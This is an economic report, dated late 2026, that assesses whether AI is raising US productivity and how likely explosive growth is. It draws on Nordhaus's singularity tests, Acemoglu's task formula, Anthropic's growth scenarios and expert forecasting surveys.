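Some economists who doubted that AI was affecting aggregate productivity have changed their minds. Jason Furman, for example, said in March 2026 that it might be. Productivity had grown by 2.8% over the previous year and was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office forecast before the pandemic. Growth over four quarters has since slipped to 2.4%, even though AI has become much more capable and more firms have adopted it. If AI were the main cause of the faster growth, we would expect growth to have risen. AI probably added a few tenths of a percentage point to growth in 2025, and perhaps more in 2026, but it explains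 little of the improvement before that.

### Evidence from Europe

European countries have access to nearly the same AI as the United States, so comparing the two helps test whether AI explains American productivity growth. The European Central Bank calculated in 2024 that output per hour rose by a total of 0.9% in the euro area between late 2019 and mid-2024, compared with 6.7% in the United States. Few firms in either place had made much use of generative AI by then, so the American lead must have come mostly from other causes. This supports the view of the Federal Reserve Board's staff.

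Studies of European firms and workers are more favourable to AI, though not consistently. In one study in Imas's review, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues analysed data from 2019 to 2024 on more than 12,000 European firms and found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. About 45% of large firms and 24% of small ones had adopted it. If a third of the economy gained 4%, total output per hour would rise by about 1.3%. Over five years, that would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year, too little to stand out in national statistics.

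The most detailed evidence on workers comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys with official records for 25,000 people in 11 occupations where AI is useful. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either earnings or working hours. This makes a large hidden boom unlikely in that period, although productivity may still have risen, since workers may have done more in the same hours for the same pay.

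More recently, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

A modest AI boom and an approaching singularity would affect economic data differently. Nordhaus used a model to work out what economists should look for. The key number in the model is σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is above 1, firms replace so much labour as machines improve that capital earns a growing share of income. Once that share nears 100%, the slow growth of the workforce no longer limits economic growth.

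As with full automation, growth then keeps rising because better machines pay for more machines. But the process starts slowly. In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ at 1.25 and machines improving by 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to exceed the range of his chart. It passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, only when capital earns about 80% of income.

He derived six tests from this model. The first is whether σ is above 1, and the second is whether productivity growth is rising. The third is whether the economy is shifting towards capital, and the fourth is whether the capital stock, adjusted for quality, is growing faster and faster relative to output. The fifth is whether the economy is shifting towards information capital, such as computers and software.

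The sixth addresses the possibility that statistics greatly understate how much computers are improving. If they did, airlines and other industries that use computers would get more out of them than their recorded spending could explain, and the excess would show up as fast TFP growth in those industries.

Nordhaus's data ended around 2015. The last column below is this report's own, previously unpublished update to late 2026.

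| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous: his estimates ran from about 0.5 to 1.3 | Ambiguous, leaning negative: the recent studies cited by Jones and Tonetti range from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s | Failed: growth in output per hour is near its post-war average |
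| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed, but about a century away | Passed, still about 70 years away |
| The capital stock is accelerating relative to output | Failed: the ratio had been falling slowly | Not updated: economists disagree about which direction would count |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed, but more than a century away | Passed |
| Productivity is growing fast outside information technology | Failed: only computers and electronics stood out | Failed: manufacturing output per hour fell slightly over the past year |

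The update of the sixth test is crude, because it uses labour productivity instead of TFP and because manufacturing includes some computer makers. Still, factory output is easier to measure than the output of most services, so gains from better computers that are hidden elsewhere should show up in manufacturing.

For information capital, the update relies on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others. The lab drops the capital-output test because it expects the ratio to fall eventually, as each machine produces more. For example, if machines did all the work and each produced 10% more every year, the ratio of machines to output would halve in about seven years, without adjusting for the machines' quality.

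The Stanford lab compares each of its 12 indicators with the range of values that ordinary fluctuations around the indicator's 2010 level could produce. A value in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one in the top twentieth as strong evidence. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. Chance would put two or three of the 12 in the top fifth, so six is more than expected. But the two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, continued trends that began long before generative AI. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

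Five months after Brynjolfsson announced the take-off, the tracker run by the lab he directs rated both labour productivity and total factor productivity as neutral. This doesn't contradict him, because the tracker tests for explosive growth and he claimed only a productivity boom.

One neutral but neglected indicator is the share of spending on electronics that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier along the way. That share is flat or falling slightly. If it reached 100%, machines could build more machines without human labour, and the number of robots could grow as fast as the factories allowed.

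One commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objects that Nordhaus's tests use little data from a short period and depend heavily on his model. He also projected his dates by extending straight lines, whereas a singularity is by definition a process that speeds up. The failed tests are good evidence that explosive growth had not begun when he ran them, but the dates for the passed tests are a poor guide to when it might begin.

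### What the falling labour share means

Capital's rising share of income has attracted more attention in 2026 than any of Nordhaus's other signs, because labour's share has fallen to a record low. Labour's share was between 60% and 65% for decades after World War II and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7% in private business outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

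The share that doesn't go to workers is therefore 47.3%. If it keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus used, it will reach 80% in about 2096, close to his own date of 2100. The record low in the workers' share is therefore what we would expect from his old trend.

Extrapolating from a shorter period gives a very different date. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the labour share was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, one percentage point higher than two quarters later. At that pace, the non-labour share would reach 80% in about 2043. But two quarters are far too few to establish a trend, and revisions to the data may explain part of the drop.

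Taxes also explain part of the recent fall in labour's share. The official measure is workers' pay divided by the value of everything businesses produce, including customs duties and sales taxes. Suppose output worth $100 is split into $55 for workers, $40 for owners and $5 for these taxes. If new customs duties add $3 to prices, the total rises to $103 and labour's share falls from 55% to 53.4%, even though workers and owners receive the same amounts as before.

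The economist Joel Prakken removes these taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). On this measure, labour's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but has not declined since ChatGPT's release. Prakken considers a falling labour share the surest sign that AI agents are replacing workers. His data end in the first quarter of 2026, before the latest drop.

The long decline in the labour share since 2000 remains after this correction, though its causes are unclear. Nordhaus warned that part of the rise in capital's share might come from housing or measurement errors. Profits can also rise because companies face less competition. The labour share therefore passes his test, but this does not show that machines are close to doing all the work.

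### How large and how long a change would have to be

If AI speeds up productivity growth, Syverson expects the important questions to be by how much and for how long. The internet boom is a useful benchmark for both. Output per hour grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and then slowed, so a few years of 3% growth would not be unprecedented.

Productivity growth would have to average about 3.5% for five years, or 3.1% for ten, to be clearly above the post-war average of 2.2%. This estimate assumes that quarterly growth differs from its trend by 3 percentage points, which implies that annual growth differs by about 1.5 points and averages over several years by less. By the same standard, the rise from 1.5% before the pandemic to 2.3% since could still be chance.

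| What is happening | Size and length of the change | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| A normal boom | Output per hour grows by up to about 3% a year for less than a decade | TFP speeds up, then slows again |
| An AI boom | At least 3.5% a year for five years, or more than 3% for over a decade | TFP follows labour productivity, and the industries that use AI most pull away from the rest |
| The start of explosive growth | GDP growth passes 5% and then 10% without levelling off | Capital's share of income climbs towards 80%, even without taxes in the figures |

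These thresholds are approximate, and a smaller AI boom could easily go unnoticed. A single year of fast growth would not be enough for the last row, because US GDP also grew by about 6% in 2021 as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

The length of a productivity boom depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare it with the light bulb, the electric dynamo and the microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity growth only while they were spreading. Dynamos led to decades of further inventions. Microscopes improved research, and if AI does the same on a large enough scale, each advance could speed up the next.

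A normal boom and the start of a singularity might still look alike in the early years. Suppose US growth is already hyperbolic, starting at 2.5% a year with φ equal to 1, so that the equation reaches infinity in 40 years. Growth would average 2.9% over the first decade, about the same as in the internet boom. It would reach 5% after 20 years and 10% after 30. Economists could tell the two apart only in the second decade, when a normal boom would have faded but hyperbolic growth would still be accelerating.

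## Calculated estimates for the next ten to fifteen years

AI has so far added at most a few tenths of a percentage point to US growth, which is too little to extrapolate from. Economists instead estimate its future effect by working out which tasks AI will do and how much that will save. Their results range from almost no effect to growth of 15% a year, mostly because they put different numbers into nearly the same formula.

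### Adding up the savings

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu set out the formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper that the journal Economic Policy published in 2025. It multiplies four numbers:

gain in TFP = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of the cost

In Acemoglu's calculation, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, $20 of every $100 that the economy produces pays for tasks that AI can affect. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which is $4.60 worth. Labour accounts for 53.5% of that, or $2.46, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost, or 66 cents. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by 0.66% over the decade, less than 0.07 percentage points a year. If capital keeps pace, GDP rises by about 1.1%.

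The multiplication relies on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. In a competitive economy, making a task 10% cheaper raises total productivity by 10% of that task's share of spending. This is accurate for small changes but less so for larger ones.

Acemoglu treats 0.66% as an upper limit. The 27% saving is the average of two early experiments, in which ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and an AI assistant made call-centre staff 14% more productive. These tasks are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to recognise. Acemoglu expects smaller savings on tasks where the right answer depends on context, such as treating a persistent cough. Allowing for such tasks reduces his estimate by a fifth, to less than 0.53%.

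### Which inputs are out of date

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and get 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The share of tasks that AI can affect accounts for almost half of the difference. Using other readings of the evidence, they get between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year.

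Two years of experience now help to judge between them. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate the same inputs as of mid-2026. They use records of how people use Claude at work, a Census Bureau survey of firms, and trials of AI tools.

| Input | Acemoglu, after ten years | Aghion and Bunel, after ten years | Mid-2026 |
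|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 10% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 26–36% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.2–0.3% |

By this rough count, AI has already delivered between a third and a half of what Acemoglu expected by 2034, so his total is almost certainly too low. But AI is well behind the average pace Aghion and Bunel's estimate requires, and they will be right only if adoption speeds up.

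The 23% is the most outdated of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a study of when computer vision would be cheap enough to replace workers, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has since fallen about 13-fold a year. Price is now only a small part of why firms don't use AI. The 20% is also outdated because it reflects what language models could do in 2023, when none could finish a day-long programming task.

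The 27% savings estimate has held up better than one might expect. Trials still find savings of about that size, partly because people have to check and correct what AI produces. An agent that finishes a whole job alone could save far more, but so far agents do this mainly in software. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reproduces posts in which Acemoglu himself accepts that current models have impressive capabilities. He worries that companies are building a "distorted intelligence" that performs well without people's general good sense.

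TIME reported a higher estimate from an earlier Anthropic study. The study estimated that if the AI models of the time were fully adopted within a decade, they would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and 1.1 points to annual TFP growth.

Even generous inputs to the formula don't produce explosive growth. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of US workers. If AI did all of their work within ten years and more than doubled productivity at every task, total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by about 3 points a year. If capital kept pace, GDP would grow by roughly 7% a year, and then the boost would end. However, the formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out gains from new medicines or materials.

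### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and his co-authors use the formula as the core of a larger model of the US economy up to 2030. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work). Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
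| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's tasks done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

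The scenarios also differ in how easily people change occupation. In the modest scenario, an unemployed cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work is 17% as effective as a search for another cognitive job, compared with 4% in the extreme scenario. In the extreme scenario, almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and those still employed earn 11.5% less than they would without AI. Workers in other occupations earn 34% more because their work has become the scarce part of production.

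GDP rises much more than TFP in these scenarios. In the substantial scenario, AI raises TFP by only about 3%, but automation also makes machines more profitable, so firms build more of them. The resulting 14% increase in the capital stock adds about another 5% to GDP.

The model assumes a productivity gain for each task rather than calculating how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says self-improving AI would likely drive the extreme scenario, but the assumed gains already include any such progress. Research in the wider economy adds little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound because better research doesn't speed up automation in their model. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, feedback between AI and research makes technology explode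 within six years.

Even if everything in the extreme scenario came true, office work alone could not sustain growth of 15.4%, which is the pace at one moment while AI is spreading rapidly through that work. If the scenario's adoption curves continued after 2030, the simple formula would give a TFP gain of about 8.5 points in 2031 but less than 5 in 2035, because little cognitive work would be left for AI to take over. Robots would then have to take over physical work to keep growth high. The paper stops at 2030 largely because it leaves robots out.

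Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Jones's other work suggests caution about the extreme scenario. In his slow simulation with Tonetti, AI raises income per person only 3% by 2040.

### What people would buy

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that economists who build such scenarios calculate how much AI could produce but rarely ask what people would want it for. An hour of good reading light once took three hours of work to pay for, and electricity has cut that to under half a second. But once everyone had enough light, making it even cheaper did little for growth. Electricity generation is about 2% of UK GDP today, and printing is 0.5%. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink too, as spending moves towards things that depend on human relationships and trust.

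Anthropic's model already includes part of this by setting the elasticity of substitution σ to 0.5, so when a task gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total. Electricity's small share today also doesn't measure how much growth it caused while it was spreading, the stage AI will be at in 2030.

Her objection is stronger against the extreme scenario. People who lose their jobs cut their spending, so firms sell less and may lay off more staff. Korinek and his co-authors acknowledge that their model can't produce this spiral. With unemployment near 12% and labour's share of income down from 60% to 45%, the spiral would be a serious risk. Governments could counter it with benefits or tax cuts if they acted within months, and growth of 15% would bring in plenty of revenue to pay for these measures.

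### Why Moll and Imas expect 4% to 5%

Moll and Imas expect much more from AI than Acemoglu did, but they still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. That baseline would have been considered optimistic in 2024. Reaching it would take about 1.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth every year, more than twice Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

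They suggest first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6% a year, and after another 15 years it is 100 times as large. Growth also can't jump suddenly. If it rose steadily from 2%, it would have to reach about 7.5% by the end of the 15 years for the economy to double.

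This is a useful check on careless predictions, but it only replaces one intuition with another. At 10% growth, China's economy quadrupled in 15 years, which few people would have guessed.

They then concede that once machines can run without workers, a textbook growth model with quite ordinary-looking assumptions can produce growth of 10%, or even 100%.

They doubt whether the real economy would meet those assumptions, one of which is that automation is fast and reaches every industry. AI did about 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026 by Anthropic's figures, so even the extreme scenario requires a 20-fold increase in three and a half years.

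People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. Moll and Imas doubt this because of messy jobs, services that people want from other people, and scarce physical inputs. Suppose automated goods make up half of spending and their output grows by 20% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Total growth starts at 10.5%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.5, growth falls below 4% within ten years, because automated goods become cheap and their share of spending shrinks. Checking AI's work could be one of the scarce services. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that growth will depend on how much output people have time to verify.

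Someone must be able to buy the extra output, and firms must be willing to invest in producing it. Owners of capital tend to save more of their income than workers do, so if income shifts towards them, new machines have to make up a larger share of output. Firms will order those machines only if they expect customers later.

Moll and Imas also name two assumptions about AI itself: that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain, and that automated research makes technology grow explosively.

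They say that double-digit growth requires all of these assumptions to hold. That claim is too strong for a single year, since growth reaches 15% in Anthropic's extreme scenario with almost no contribution from faster research outside AI. It is more convincing for a decade of such growth, because the first burst of automation would not last that long.

They think people in AI companies generalise from their own surroundings and so expect too much. A programmer who watches AI take over most of the coding in a year may not notice how little has changed in a hospital or on a building site.

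Moll has also bet on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll's side loses if US output per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of that below 20%. Moll could win even if his and Imas's baseline is far too low, because he would not have to pay if growth reached 12% a year.

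### The best reply to Moll and Imas

Listing five assumptions makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is, because the assumptions tend to hold or fail together. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 3%. But AI and robots that could do nearly any job would spread automation to every industry, take over the messy jobs, make investment in machines more profitable and run laboratory experiments. If such machines had a 25% chance of arriving in time, the probability of double-digit growth might be much closer to 25% than to 3%.

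Growth could also speed up before automation is complete. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, the research group Epoch AI says that building a detailed model of AI and the economy convinced it that large accelerations happen more easily than it had thought, despite the bottlenecks sceptics emphasise.

This reply is weaker over ten years than over 15 or 20 because the robots have to be built first. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, and the number was growing by roughly 9% a year. At that rate, it would take more than 60 years to reach a billion, but if the number doubled every year, it would take less than eight. Moll and Imas are therefore probably right about the next few years, but their case for the early 2040s depends on robot numbers growing far more slowly than doubling every year.

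### How much an economy would have to invest

Fast growth takes an enormous amount of investment, even when nothing else stands in the way. Each year, investment has to replace worn-out capital and add whatever the growth of the capital stock requires:

investment as a share of output = (growth of capital + depreciation) × (capital / output)

Suppose that capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, the values Jones and Tonetti use.

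| Growth of capital per year | Share of output invested | The same if capital were twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 19% |
| 30% | 87.5% | 44% |

The top row is close to what the United States does now. An investment share of 37.5% is high but possible, and China has invested more than 40% of its GDP for most of the past two decades. At 87.5%, only an eighth of output would be left for households and public services, compared with four fifths today. If output grew by 30% a year, consumption would take about seven years to return to its present level. Few people would choose this, although the owners of the machines might.

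Fast growth requires less investment when capital is more productive. If a machine produces twice as much for the same price, the economy needs half as much capital for each dollar of output, which halves every figure in the table. Continuing improvement helps even more. If machines do all the work and become 10% more productive every year, output can grow by 30% a year while capital grows by only about 20%. Investment then falls from 62.5% of output to about 31% after seven years.

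Faster depreciation works against this, since AI chips can lose a fifth of their value in a year. With depreciation at 20%, growth of 30% would require investing 62.5% of output, even if capital were twice as productive as today.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much people save. In the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model of automation, the economy grows by either 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

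By the same arithmetic, the weakest part of Anthropic's extreme scenario is how fast capital would have to grow. The scenario's figures for GDP and capital's share of income imply a capital stock roughly 55% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Nearly all of the extra capital would have to be built in three and a half years, so the capital stock would grow by about 15% a year. Capital in this model starts at 3.5 times annual output, so investment would take about 70% of GDP, compared with about 25% without AI. Korinek and his co-authors reply that the whole world would finance the new computing power, and that companies can build it in a year or two. But other countries would also want capital for their own AI. According to The State of AI, if the capital stock responds half as strongly, GDP in 2030 is 21.3% higher than without AI, instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9.2% lower.

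Actual AI investment is still small relative to the economy, although it is very large for a few companies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion on capital in 2026, and Tom's Hardware put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion. The 2026 figure equals about 2.3% of US GDP, though some of the money goes to other countries or is unrelated to AI. To raise the growth of capital from 3% to 10% a year, the United States would have to invest an extra 17.5% of GDP, almost eight times what these companies planned to spend.

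If their spending kept growing by 80% a year, it would pass that level around 2030. Investors would have to believe that profits would grow just as fast. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026), which presents research by finance professor Jessica Wachter, warns that current spending may already require productivity in the AI sector to nearly triple. That would be much easier than tripling productivity across the economy.

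If spending stayed at its present level of $740 billion a year, the stock of AI capital would soon stop growing. Assuming the equipment lasts five years, the stock would level off at about $3.7 trillion, because all of the money would then go on replacing old machines.

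## What forecasters expect and how accurate they have been

Economic models show what could happen under given assumptions, but not how likely people think those outcomes are. Most survey respondents expect AI to speed up US growth only slightly.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

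Respondents estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

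On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table combines the two groups of AI experts into one and shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth in 2045–49.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | GDP growth, all things considered | GDP growth after rapid progress | 80% range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
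| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists also forecast 2.5% growth for 2025–29, or 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. If machines become better than people at most tasks, even AI experts' median forecast is for less than 6% growth, compared with the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

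Official projections are lower still. Of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared, eight put growth in 2025–29 at between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office put it at 2.8%. The two projections for 2045–49 are 1.3% and 1.6%. If the population grows by 0.2% a year, output per person would rise by 1.1% to 1.4% a year. That is well below the long-run US rate of 2%, but slightly too fast to count as stagnation even by Gordon's definition of half the historical pace.

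Two weaknesses could bias the survey's results. Fewer than 150 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

### Why economists expect modest growth

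The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, groups the reasons economists gave for their forecasts. Many wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that work that only people can do would hold back the rest. Others expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to offset some of AI's benefits. Some pointed to shortages of energy and chips, or noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. A few feared that rapid progress would lead to war, unrest or so many people leaving work that GDP suffered.

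The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles. Some of them thought GDP might stop being a useful measure. For example, it isn't clear whether US GDP would include goods made in space.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s. By then, firms would have had 15 to 20 years to adopt the technology of the rapid scenario. If delays were the main obstacle, growth should be much faster in the second period, but economists forecast only 3.5%, compared with 3.3% in the first.

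This is partly because they expect fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast is that labour productivity grows by 4% a year in the late 2040s, while the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62.6% to 55%. Still, 4% productivity growth is only about one percentage point faster than during the internet boom.

### What economists disagree about

Karger and his co-authors used the economists' answers to test whether people disagree mainly about AI or about the economy. They started with the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible growth rates are spread. The law of total variance splits this into separate sources:

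| Source of variance in GDP growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% | 75% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. They disagree with each other almost entirely about how AI would affect growth, rather than about how fast AI will advance.

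The 0.3% is less surprising given that it depends on how much growth differs between the scenarios, as well as on how much people disagree about their likelihood. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But these economists expect rapid AI to add only about one point to growth in 2025–29, so this threefold difference in probability changes their overall forecast by just 0.13 points. If they expected the rapid scenario to bring 30% growth, the same difference would change the forecast by about 3.7 points.

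The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about the economy. It does the same with disagreement about AI progress after 2030, when the scenarios end. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different capabilities in the same scenario, though they think this had a limited effect.

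The finding is good evidence that economists' growth forecasts don't depend much on how fast they expect AI to advance. In February 2026, respondents to another of the institute's surveys thought rapid progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

### AI insiders and economists

The most extreme forecasts come from outside this survey. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30. After ten years, the lowest would make the economy less than 1% larger than it would otherwise be, and the highest would make it about 13 times as large.

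A related chart by Cunningham divides forecasters into AI insiders and economists. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to growth, while the insiders expect much more. Moll and Imas, whose own baseline is total growth of 4% to 5%, quote several insiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy to double, possibly more than once, during the 2030s.

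Cunningham thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. The forecasts partly support this view, because they rest on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated growth of 18% a year by assuming that machines could do every task within 20 years.

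Some of the highest growth figures come from researchers who don't expect growth that fast. Epoch AI's model produces growth of 30% a year, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he doesn't predict that for the United States over the next ten years.

However, the survey suggests that agreeing on how fast AI will progress would not end the dispute. When no scenario was specified, AI experts' growth forecast for the late 2040s was half a percentage point higher than economists'. When both groups assumed the same rapid progress, the difference grew to 1.8 points. AI experts also expected far less growth than Aschenbrenner or Douglas, so the best-known insiders may not be typical of people who work on AI.

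### Why debate changed few minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially said 5%, and the median AI expert said 25%.

Participants then read each other's arguments. They could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well and for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their estimate to 2.5% and the AI experts' estimate was still 25%, so the gap had widened from fivefold to tenfold.

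In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The study narrowed a 20-point gap between the two sides by about one point, and Asterisk counts it as another failure to converge. This shows how persistent disagreements about AI can be, but it isn't direct evidence about economic forecasts.

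A sceptic about explosive growth writes in Asterisk that the arguments on both sides are too weak to change anyone's mind. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers can keep whichever view they already held.

People's starting beliefs depend on which history they consider relevant. Someone who looks at 150 years of steady US growth will think an explosion in growth very unlikely. In an earlier debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one participant looked back to the start of farming and said that accelerations of this size may be historically normal.

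By Bayes' rule, seeing an event that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as it is otherwise should raise a superforecaster's probability of an explosion from 2.5% to 4.9%, and an AI expert's from 25% to 40%. To raise the superforecaster's to 25%, the event would have to be 13 times as likely if an explosion is coming as it is otherwise. Several years of US growth above 5% might be evidence of that strength, but another theoretical model would not be.

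### How forecasts of AI have done

AI's recent progress gives some idea of who has been forecasting well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

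| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
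| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers in 2024) | 2026 |

Todd predicted that models would score 97% on FrontierMath by 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, yet models came close to that score more than three years early. The coding part of Karger and colleagues' slow scenario has probably also come true four years early, since public models can now complete some programming tasks that take people up to 27 hours.

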